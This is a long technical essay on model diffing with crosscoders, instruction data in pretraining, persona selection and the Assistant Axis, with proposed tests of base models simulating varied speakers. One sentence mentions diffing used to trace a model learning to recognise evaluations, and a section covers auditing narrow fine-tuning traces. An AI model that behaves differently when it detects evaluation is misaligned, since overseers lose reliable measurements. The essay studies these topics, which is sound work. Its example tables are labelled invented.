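Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using web text and chats. The standard crosscoder keeps the number of active features low with an L1 penalty, which it adds to the reconstruction error:

penalty = Σⱼ fⱼ·(‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

This penalty can make a feature look chat-only in two ways. In complete shrinkage, the base model has the concept but uses it less than the chat model does, and the penalty shrinks the base direction to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Suppose a shared feature has strength 1 and norm 1 in each model, so its penalty is 2. Two separate features of strength 1, each with norm 1 in one model and 0 in the other, have the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature.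 The researchers found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in almost the same direction.

To detect these errors, they developed latent scaling. It takes the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiplier β that best explains the base model's activations over many texts xᵢ:

βⱼ,base = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β·fⱼ(xᵢ)·dⱼ,chat − h_base(xᵢ)‖²

The same calculation with h_chat gives βⱼ,chat. The ratio νⱼ = βⱼ,base / βⱼ,chat is near 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and near 1 if both models have it equally. The researchers also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A high ratio in the reconstructed part indicates decoupling, because other features already represent the concept. A high ratio in the missed part indicates shrinkage.

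To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, here an average of 100 per token. Splitting a shared feature now uses two of those places instead of one, so training favours the shared version. In the table, a chat-only label counts as false if latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

| Model | Crosscoder | Labelled chat-only | False labels |
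|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |

The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer features labelled chat-only than the L1 crosscoder, but more that were truly specific to the chat model. Among its 3,176 Gemma features with the highest relative norms, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the same number from the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 BatchTopK features were labelled chat-only, so at least 167 that passed this stricter test were left out. The 0.9 cut-off therefore gives a reliable but incomplete list for Gemma.

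Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much the next-token probabilities differed from the real chat model's. Adding all the features reduced this difference by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. But over full responses, adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the difference slightly more than adding the features did. A concept's absence from the crosscoder's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that post-training did not change it.

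Crosscoders also favour shared features, because one shared feature can reduce the error for both models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference h_chat − h_base. It closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the features that only one model had, but it usually also mislabelled more shared ones. That trade-off may suit a safety audit, where a missed change could be dangerous. It is less suitable for working out what post-training added, because it can make something the base model already had look new.

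### Chat-only features and the chat template

Many of Gemma's chat-only features have a clear meaning. One responds to "When were you scared?" with a strength of 57.1, compared with 15.7 for "When are people scared?" Another responds when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Several relate to refusals and have different triggers, including harmful instructions and stereotypes.

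About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the chat template's marker tokens. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the output at least as close to the real chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features they had ranked. Much of Gemma's chat behaviour therefore depends on what the model computes at these few tokens.

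This makes a chat-only label harder to interpret. A base model that has never learned the markers can't have a feature that responds to them, even if it has the concept that the feature represents. A chat-only feature may therefore mean that the chat model learned a new concept, or only that it learned to associate the markers with a concept the base model already had.

In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Connor Kissane trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two Gemma models but marked turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead of the chat template. When Minder and colleagues analysed this crosscoder, they found that 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 version. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both explain the lower number. Training two otherwise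 identical crosscoders, one on text with the template and one on the same text with plain labels, would help separate these explanations.

### Why "shared" gives no date

Latent scaling and BatchTopK solve the problem of a crosscoder labelling a feature as absent from the base model when it is present. Instruction data in pretraining creates a different problem, which remains even if every label is correct. Suppose a model learns from chats in mid-training to recognise when a user is asking for advice, and post-training leaves that feature unchanged. The base and chat models both have the feature, so a perfect crosscoder will label it shared. A researcher who assumes that shared features were learned from ordinary human text will then be wrong about where this one came from.

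Instruction data in pretraining mostly makes the diff underestimate the total contribution of assistant training, because it moves assistant features from the chat-only group to the shared group. A correctly labelled chat-only feature still shows that something changed after the base checkpoint, however much instruction data that checkpoint was trained on. Some base models share a refusal direction with their chat versions, and that direction could also come from instruction data in pretraining.

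Even a chat-only feature may not be entirely new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept learned in post-training from an existing one that now responds to different text. About 60% of the 109 matched pairs in the L1 crosscoder responded mainly in different contexts, which suggests that post-training sometimes changes when the model uses a concept it already had.

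### Adding a third checkpoint

To find out when a feature appeared, researchers need a checkpoint from before training on the instruction data. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders that compare three checkpoints at once. Each feature has one strength per token and a separate direction for each checkpoint. Bayazit et al. used checkpoints from the main pretraining of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion weights to study how the models learned grammar.

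The formula for Δ compares only two norms, but dividing each norm by the sum of all three gives a checkpoint's share of the feature:

shareⱼ,c = ‖dⱼ,c‖ / (‖dⱼ,before‖ + ‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the two-model version of this measure. Its values differ from those of Δ (norms of 2 and 1 give 0.67 for the larger norm instead of 0.75), so cut-offs for one measure don't carry over to the other.

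In the following invented example, a crosscoder compares a checkpoint from before mid-training, the released base model and the chat model. The first three columns of numbers are norms.

| What the feature responds to | Before mid-training | Base | Chat | Label from base and chat alone | When the feature appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The end of an acronym in brackets | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Shared | Main pretraining |
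| A user asking for advice | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Shared | Mid-training |
| A question about the model's own feelings | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | Chat-only | Post-training |
| An assistant's reply in an older style | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | Base-only | Mid-training, then lost in post-training |

For the advice feature, the base and chat norms give Δ = ½ · [1 + (2.2 − 2.0)/2.2] ≈ 0.55, so a two-model diff labels it shared, like the acronym feature. The three shares are about 2%, 47% and 51%, so the feature was almost absent before mid-training. A two-model diff would also be misleading for the last feature. Someone might take it for part of the model's original, pre-assistant character, but it was an assistant feature that post-training replaced.

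A real comparison would need several further checks:

- **False labels.** Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which could also shrink or split features among three checkpoints. BatchTopK is probably a better choice, with latent scaling applied to each pair of checkpoints.
- **Use as well as presence.** Bayazit and colleagues set each feature to zero and estimated how much this changed the model's preference for the grammatical word. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In Pythia, a feature for the word "man" had shares of 52%, 1% and 46% after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, so a feature can lose its importance and regain it. For assistant features, the researcher could measure the effect on refusals or direct answers instead.
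- **Choice of checkpoints.** *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that many Pythia features seemed to peak early and then fade, but that this pattern depended on including checkpoints from near the start of training. The researcher should repeat the analysis with neighbouring checkpoints to see whether a feature's apparent date changes.
- **Other new data.** Mid-training adds other kinds of text too, so a feature's date alone isn't enough to credit instruction data. As with the behaviour tests, that would take two training runs that differ only in that data.

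If the earliest checkpoint was trained on web data from after ChatGPT's release, the design can show that an assistant feature existed before training on the deliberately added data, but not that the feature came from human writing.

### How far this affects Gemma

The Gemma 2 2B results compare only the base and chat models, so they can't show whether any shared features came from instruction data. Kissane avoided the official template because it "often breaks the base model", which suggests that the base model saw little or no text in that format. This is much weaker evidence against training on chats, because Gemma's developers could have removed the template from any instruction data they used, as OLMo 3's developers did.

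Other findings suggest that Gemma's base model had at least learned about chatbots. Dumas and colleagues replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's a few at a time. When they asked the early mixtures "Who trained you?", the answer was "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The answer changed to Gemma, trained by Google, only after they had replaced the layers up to about 20 to 25. They presume that the chat layers represented the speaker as a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from pretraining. Kissane also found a base-only feature that seems to respond when an assistant begins its reply. The L1 penalty may have caused the feature to be wrongly labeled base-only, but a feature with a strong base direction must represent something in the base model.

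Instruction data isn't needed to explain either finding. A model could learn the name from web articles about ChatGPT, and people wrote dialogues with phone assistants long before 2022. In its original crosscoder study, Anthropic found a base-model feature for such dialogues. It is unknown how much instruction data Gemma's developers used. The 134 chat-only features are still good evidence of what post-training changed, but the shared features shouldn't be used as evidence of what a model learns from human text alone.

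### Diffs between successive stages

Comparing checkpoints that are closer together should also make the differences easier to interpret. *SAE on activation differences*, a short study of Gemma 2 2B, says that the base and chat models differ in too many ways and that closer checkpoints could help. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic has done something similar internally, using model diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise evaluations during training.

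Several studies from 2026 compare public checkpoints from successive training stages, though none seems to have used a crosscoder to trace assistant features from before mid-training to the chat model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) comes closest for post-training. It tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information from earlier in its input, and whether a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) could find it.

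| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Recall failures in 400 tests |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58 |
| After training on preferred and rejected responses | 49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48 |

The probe's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off, so nearly all of the measured change came from the stage most like instruction data in mid-training. But the comparison starts at the released base model, and the study notes that it doesn't establish which stage formed the underlying representation. The probe might have been even less accurate on a checkpoint from before mid-training, in which case mid-training would already have produced part of the improvement.

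*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared the embeddings of 15 checkpoints from an OLMo model's main pretraining and 15 from its mid-training, and found a clearer pattern of change in mid-training. This fits the view that data used late in training has a strong effect, but changes in embeddings don't show which concepts the model learned or whether instruction data caused the changes.

Newer methods also distinguish between kinds of change in features that would otherwise all be labelled "shared". *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the angle between a feature's directions in the two models to help sort shared features into those that post-training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) trains a separate dictionary for each stage, initializing each from the previous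 one so that the features stay matched. This can reveal a gradual rotation that a single dictionary would average out. The study applied the method to a language model that had learned to process images, but it would also suit the step from main pretraining to mid-training.

The checkpoints for such a study already exist. Mao and colleagues used a public OLMo 2 7B checkpoint from the end of main pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, and others from 5, 13, 26 and 50 billion tokens into mid-training. Adding the four checkpoints from the recall study would give a nearly complete sequence from a model trained on web text to an assistant.

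### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some training leaves such strong traces that researchers can find them without a crosscoder. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words, which for the baking model included "Culinary". They also added the averages to each fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, and the baking model responded to a request for a joke about a physicist with text about cakes.

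An AI agent given these activation results and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. Without the activation results, an agent with 50 chances did so for 39%. The traces were also detectable when the fine-tuned chat model was compared with its original base model, even though that comparison included everything ordinary post-training had changed. In tests of five sets of false facts on two models, the agent did about as well as before.

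The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text better.

Mixing in pretraining data mostly removed the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning texts and added up to 80,000 web texts. Just 4,000 web texts reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. The models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left minimal or no detectable traces.

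These results make narrowly fine-tuned models poor stand-ins for chat models when researchers test diffing methods, because detecting training on a single topic, such as cake, is much easier than finding what ordinary post-training changed. They also suggest that this method would miss instruction data in mid-training, which is varied and heavily diluted. OLMo 3's mix had about 2.6 tokens of other text for every token of instruction, question-answer or reasoning text, more dilution than in any of the mixing experiments. The method might therefore clearly detect a developer's last-minute training on one narrow task in a "base" release but find no trace of a million varied chats.

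## Using a base model to simulate many kinds of speaker

Some people want a base model so they can simulate many kinds of speaker. A novelist may need dialogue for a dozen characters, and a social scientist may want answers from a thousand imaginary respondents. Both need the speakers to be convincing and not to sound like an AI assistant. Research on activations is relevant to the range of speakers a model can simulate, because it shows that base models represent many character traits, some of them from very early in pretraining. It doesn't show how often a model will write as each character, and instruction data probably does most of its harm by changing how often each one appears.

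### The base model as a simulator

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of whatever might have produced the text so far. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits janus and several others with this idea and compares a base model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story. In a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. Predicting the next comment in a forum argument likewise requires some model of the people arguing.

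The view can be written as an equation. If s stands for a kind of speaker, then

p(next token | text) = Σₛ p(s | text) · p(next token | s, text)

The first factor is the probability that a speaker of kind s wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that such a speaker would write a given token next. The equation describes the model's predictions, but the model may not calculate the two factors separately.

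Instruction data can change the first factor greatly. Suppose that chatbots wrote 1% of the recipes in one model's training data and 20% in another's, and that an opening sentence is four times as likely in a chatbot's recipe as in a person's. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a chatbot is writing is about 4% for the first model and 50% for the second. If the user adds a date of 1931 and the name of a parish newsletter, both figures should fall close to zero, because chatbots rarely write recipes with such headings. A model trained on a lot of instruction data may therefore simulate a well-specified author well, but still write as an assistant when the opening is short or ambiguous.

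### Selecting one character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic use the simulator view to explain post-training. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers the user in a dialogue. A base model can play the Assistant without post-training if given a suitable prompt. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this by putting fourteen examples of helpful conversations before the user's request.

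In its strictest form, the account treats post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is:

p(persona after training) ∝ p(persona before training) · p(training responses | persona)

Training a model on a response makes it more likely to simulate characters who would give that response. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. On the persona selection account, the bird names were evidence of a nineteenth-century speaker, so the model's other answers also reflected that speaker's beliefs.

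Most of the evidence for the theory comes from results that researchers already had, and explaining a known result is easier than predicting a new one. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict form somewhat too strong and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the weaker form explains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, also notes that longer and more intensive post-training may make assistants less like any character from pretraining.

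The most useful experiment for choosing a simulator involves a coin toss. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. One task was to calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, which Claude likes, and the other was to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads", which selected the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, the chat model consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each side a probability of around 50%.

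The Assistant's preferences had thus affected a passage where someone else was speaking. This is harder to notice than an offer of help in the middle of a short story, because the text still looks like the user's. A social scientist could easily miss it in a batch of simulated interviews.

A chat model may still be a useful simulator when it is prompted without chat formatting. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" this way, it continued them as if they were a line in a programmer's notebook file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. In their experience, most text that chat models write outside a dialogue resembles a base model's. They also found exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changing the subject when asked to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax. Someone who has access to a chat model but not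 its base version could therefore try removing the chat formatting, though some of the Assistant's preferences would probably remain.

### Neutral with respect to what

Simulating many kinds of speaker and studying persona selection both require a base model that doesn't already favour the Assistant. In a simulation, every unwanted assistant takes the place of another speaker. If mid-training has already made the Assistant more probable, comparing the base and chat models will miss part of the persona selection. The coin-toss experiment also relied on the base model to show what happens without a preference, so a base model that already favoured the Assistant's choice would have made the effect of post-training look smaller.

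A base model that "doesn't favour the Assistant" can be neutral only relative to a stated corpus, such as English web pages from before November 2022. It should produce each kind of speaker about as often as that corpus would lead a reader to expect. Neutrality can't mean that every speaker is equally likely, because nobody could list all the kinds of speaker and any pretraining corpus makes some more common than others. The web, for example, has far more product reviewers than lighthouse keepers, and a developer changes the proportions again by filtering and repeating pages.

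The model's loss provides a partial measure of this. If q is the distribution of text in the stated corpus and p is the model's, the average loss on new documents from the corpus is

loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the unpredictability of the corpus, which is the same for every model. KL(q ‖ p) is zero if the model's probabilities match the corpus exactly and grows as they diverge. A researcher can compare the loss before and after mid-training on each kind of text, such as forum posts, letters and fiction. If it rises on forum posts while falling on question-answer pages, mid-training has made the model less faithful to how people write on forums. This measurement isn't sufficient, because it scores the model on human text one token at a time. When the model generates text, one assistant-like sentence makes the next more likely, so a small error in the probabilities can grow into a complete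 change of speaker.

Stating which corpus a model should match also exposes an ambiguity in models with mid-training. OLMo 3's instruction datasets were a tiny share of its whole training run but a much larger share of its mid-training mix. A model that often writes as an assistant could therefore match its last 100 billion training tokens but not the full 6 trillion. Its developer could truthfully call it a model of its training data, but a user who wanted a model of the web would still have reason to be disappointed.

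Even without instruction data, a model can learn a particular assistant character from the rest of its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues point out that later corpora include text by and about earlier chatbots, so each generation of models can learn the character from the one before. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to pretraining made the finished assistant behave better, while descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add stories about admirable AI systems to pretraining or mid-training. This may be good advice for making an assistant, but it conflicts with the interests of people who want a record of how humans write, and a single base checkpoint probably can't serve both groups equally well.

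### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) looked for the Assistant among other characters in the activations of three chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, the researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to ghost and leviathan. They then made vectors for the roles in four steps:

1. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions whose answers should depend on the speaker's character, such as what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Every combination of prompt and question gave 1,200 responses per role.
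2. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it.
3. The researchers dropped the responses that failed to express the role. They kept full and partial role-play apart, so one role could produce two vectors.
4. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in the remaining responses. The average is the role vector.

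They also collected responses to the same questions from each model in its default state, with either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the role vectors

This calculation uses only the vectors for full role-play. A role lies towards the Assistant's end of the axis if its vector points in a similar direction.

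The researchers had reason to expect this direction to be important because they had first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The strongest component ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the three models arranged the roles along it in much the same way (all correlations were above 0.92). On a scale from 0 to 1 covering all the roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end, while on the other leading components it was well inside the range. The axis and the strongest component were similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles).

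The components describe only differences among characters. On ordinary chats, they accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The researchers think most of the rest concerns the content and grammar of the response.

#### What the base model contributed

For Gemma 2 27B, the researchers compared the chat model with its base version and found that the main components were nearly identical. They concluded that the base model had probably already learned these distinctions from its pretraining corpus. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the Assistant Axes of base and post-trained models also looked very similar.

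However, the comparison of components used only responses written by the chat model. The researchers fed these responses to the Gemma base model and recorded its activations. A ghost's monologue and a consultant's report differ in vocabulary, tone and subject, and two models that can both process English will probably represent many of the same differences. The result therefore shows that the base model can distinguish these characters when it processes text about them or by them, but not that it would produce the same range of characters, or play them equally well, if it generated the text itself.

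A second experiment comes closer to testing what base models write. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models' activations while the models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They sampled 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength. When steered towards the Assistant, the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often about a spiritual or religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma became less likely to mention outgoing or anxious traits, and Llama became less likely to mention creativity and curiosity.

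The researchers suggest that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and becomes associated with being an AI in post-training. The completions fit this suggestion, since a direction learned mostly from chat transcripts might have made the models call themselves chatbots. But instruction data often contains helpful answers that don't mention who is giving them, and a model trained on many such answers could also associate the direction with a friendly professional.

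The study's design can't separate these two sources. Both base models date from 2024, well after ChatGPT's release, and the study had no comparison model trained without chat data. "Inherited from the pre-training corpus" is probably correct, but a pretraining corpus can include instruction data. A better test would run the same responses through OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after mid-training. If the components looked alike in both, instruction data from mid-training couldn't have created them. Testing a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would also rule out chatbot output from the web as a source.

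### Trait directions before any instruction data

OLMo 3's early checkpoints provide this kind of evidence for individual traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found the first usable directions 0.22% of the way through pretraining, long before the developers added any instruction data. The early web data may have contained some ChatGPT output, but schemers and rude people are so common in ordinary writing that a model can learn about them with little or no chatbot text.

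The researchers repeated the experiment with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different data mix. Its earliest available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), already had usable directions, so the result is less likely to be specific to OLMo 3. The Apertus experiment is a weaker test of timing, though, because the directions could have appeared at any point in those 210 billion tokens.

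#### How the directions change

A trait's early direction is related to its final one but far from identical. In OLMo 3, the cosine similarity between a trait's earliest usable direction and its direction at the end of pretraining was about 0.3, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. This is still well above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity close to zero. The similarity rose steadily during pretraining, and the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints came early. The early checkpoints were also closer together, so the directions were changing fastest then. Most of the change had happened before OLMo 3 reached its instruction data.

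The content of the in-character responses changed too. The researchers sorted the evil responses into four types, including harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure (sadism). Sadistic responses became more common early in OLMo 3's pretraining, and Apertus showed a similar rise. OLMo 3 also gradually wrote fewer sycophantic responses that avoided addressing a problematic view directly, but Apertus showed no such decline. The same label, such as "evil", can therefore refer to somewhat different characters at different checkpoints.

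The direction extracted for a trait also depends on how the trait is elicited. Besides describing Alex and asking what he would do, the researchers extracted the evil direction from dialogues in which Alex speaks and from short stories. All three directions made the model's text more evil, in most cases even in the formats they weren't extracted from. But the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, so there seems to be no single "evil" direction that every method finds. Testing a base model's characters in only one format may therefore measure the format as much as the character.

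#### What this says about the origin of personas

The early directions are strong evidence that instruction data doesn't create these traits, because they appeared before the model was trained on that data. The directions still worked in the finished chat model, so post-training probably adjusted existing traits rather than rebuilding them from scratch. One exception was in Apertus, where evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model.

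Moskvoretskii and colleagues can show when a model learned each of four traits, though the helpful Assistant is not among them. A model could learn about malice and flattery from novels and forums while learning from instruction data how to combine patience, neutral prose and a refusal to give dangerous advice in one speaker. *The Assistant Axis* covers that character but can't show when the model learned it, so neither study alone shows that the Assistant existed before instruction data.

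### Being able to write as a character and doing so

A direction in the activations shows that the model can represent a trait, but not how often the model will express it when nobody intervenes. In the equation for the simulator view, the direction is mainly evidence about the second factor, how a given speaker would continue the text. Instruction data could change the first factor, the probability that this speaker is writing, without changing the second.

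In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified OLMo 3 base model scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil on neutral prompts. Adding the direction from character descriptions raised the average by 12.8 points, which suggests that the model could already express the trait but almost never did by default. When the prompt explicitly described a character with a given trait, the model generally expressed that trait more often as pretraining progressed, but this rate didn't track the strength of the direction. Some checkpoints that rarely managed to write in character had directions as effective as those of much later checkpoints.

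A researcher has to sample from openings that don't specify the speaker to measure how often a character appears unprompted. If the prompt introduces Alex as a man who delights in suffering, the success rate only shows how often the model can simulate such a character when given an explicit description.

The effects of post-training on OLMo 3 hint at what instruction data might do. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage most like instruction data in mid-training, suppressed only impoliteness among the four traits. Evil and sycophancy fell later, when the developers trained the model on preferred and rejected responses. If mid-training works similarly, its instruction data may make a base model's speakers more polite without making its villains much less evil. That would still seriously distort simulations of angry forum users. This is only an inference from a different training stage, so it needs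 to be tested directly on what the model writes.

### A test of persona range

Such a test can give each checkpoint the same document openings with different authors. It needs to score how well each continuation fits its author and how often continuations switch to an assistant's style. The following design is a proposal based on the studies above, and its results are invented.

The tester writes 30 short openings on everyday subjects, such as a council's decision to close an old bridge, and attributes each one to eight different authors, which makes 240 prompts. Only the heading or byline changes. The bridge opening might appear in a letter to a local paper from a retired farmer, a post by a teenager on a gaming forum, or an item in a parish newsletter from 1931. Another 30 openings have no stated author, because a preference for the Assistant should be easiest to see where the text gives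 few clues about who is writing.

A test of how many kinds of speaker a model can simulate should include letters, dialogues, stories and descriptions. In the OLMo 3 experiments with the evil trait, 72% of the outputs from character descriptions were usable, compared with 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues. A test that used only dialogues could make a model's range look much narrower than it is.

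The tester samples five 300-token continuations per prompt from each checkpoint, at temperature 1 and without a chat template. The tester should keep all 300 tokens, since some slips happen only after the model has finished the letter or story and started on something else.

**Fidelity.** Readers see each continuation without its heading and choose which of the eight authors wrote it. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The same readers also judge real human texts by similar authors, because even genuine letters from farmers may be hard to recognise. With K authors, a for the readers' accuracy on the model's texts and h for their accuracy on human texts, the score is

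fidelity = (a − 1/K) / (h − 1/K)

If readers identify 60% of the model's authors and 80% of the human ones, the fidelity score is (0.60 − 0.125) / (0.80 − 0.125), or about 0.70. A score above 1 means that the model's farmers are easier to recognise than real farmers, probably because the model is writing caricatures.

Readers mark two kinds of slip. A hard slip is a clear change of speaker, such as an offer of further help, a remark about being an AI or the start of a conversation between a user and an assistant. In a style slip, the author stays the same but the text reads like a chatbot's, for instance when the teenager writes a bulleted list of balanced considerations. People sometimes write this way too, so the readers need to score the human texts by the same rules. Human texts from before November 2022 are best, because their authors couldn't have used ChatGPT.

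A language model can do some of the scoring, but most judge models are assistants and may treat an assistant's style as ordinary good writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings and a second judge model. A tester should at least check the judge against human ratings, particularly for style slips.

The results for two checkpoints might look like this:

| Source of the continuations | Authors identified | Fidelity | Hard slips | Style slips |
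|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 80% | 1.00 | 0% | 4% |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 58% | 0.67 | 1% | 5% |
| Released base model | 62% | 0.73 | 6% | 19% |

In this example, mid-training made the model slightly better at matching the authors it imitated but much more likely to sound like an assistant. Either score alone would have been misleading. A weak model can have no style slips because its text is too confused to resemble anyone's, including an assistant's. The tester should also report the scores for each author, because a strong model can have high average fidelity while failing badly on a few. If all the style slips come from the tax lawyer, the model may still be suitable for fiction.

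Continuations of the same opening are not independent, so the tester should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole openings rather than single texts. Like the other behaviour tests, this comparison can't separate the effect of instruction data from that of the rest of mid-training.

The coin-toss experiment makes a useful addition, because readers can't see a changed preference in a single continuation. The tester writes dialogues in which a speaker is about to report a chance outcome, and calculates

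preference = p(outcome the Assistant would like) / [p(outcome the Assistant would like) + p(the other outcome)]

Half the dialogues should swap heads and tails to cancel out any general bias toward the word "heads". If a base model still averages well above 50% for the outcome the Assistant prefers, the Assistant's preferences are affecting other speakers, even if the model's prose shows no slips.

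### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys offer a stricter test of range than fiction, because the right answers are known for the group as a whole. In a typical design, the researcher describes a respondent's age, occupation and region, adds a question from a real survey, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each answer. Averaging over many described respondents gives a simulated result to compare with the real one. One simple measure of the error is

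error = ½ · Σₖ |simulated share of answer k − real share of answer k|

Suppose 40% of real respondents support closing the bridge, 35% oppose it and 25% are unsure. If the model's respondents divide 70%, 20% and 10%, the error is half the sum of the differences (30 + 15 + 15), or 30 percentage points.

The researcher should calculate this error within each group as well as for the whole sample. A model might match the national result by giving farmers and teenagers the same opinions, in which case it has only simulated an average person repeatedly. The opposite mistake is to give every farmer the most common answer among farmers. If 60% of farmers oppose the closure, a model that makes all of them oppose it will predict most individual farmers correctly but overstate the group's opposition by 40 percentage points.

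The form of the questions can also bias a comparison of base and chat models on such a task. Survey questions usually have fixed options, so the chat model could appear to simulate public opinion better when it is only better at multiple choice. Writing the survey as an interview, in which respondents answer in their own words, reduces this advantage, as do cloze scoring and averaging over several orders of the options.

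Instruction data in pretraining could therefore help a survey simulation by giving the model practice with the format, but it may also make the simulated respondents more agreeable and moderate than the people they represent. A researcher can separate these effects by testing the checkpoints from before and after mid-training in both the lettered and the interview formats. If the later checkpoint is more accurate only with lettered options, it has mainly learned to fill in questionnaires. If its respondents also become more alike in the interviews, mid-training has probably narrowed the range of speakers it simulates.

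## Measuring output diversity and calibration

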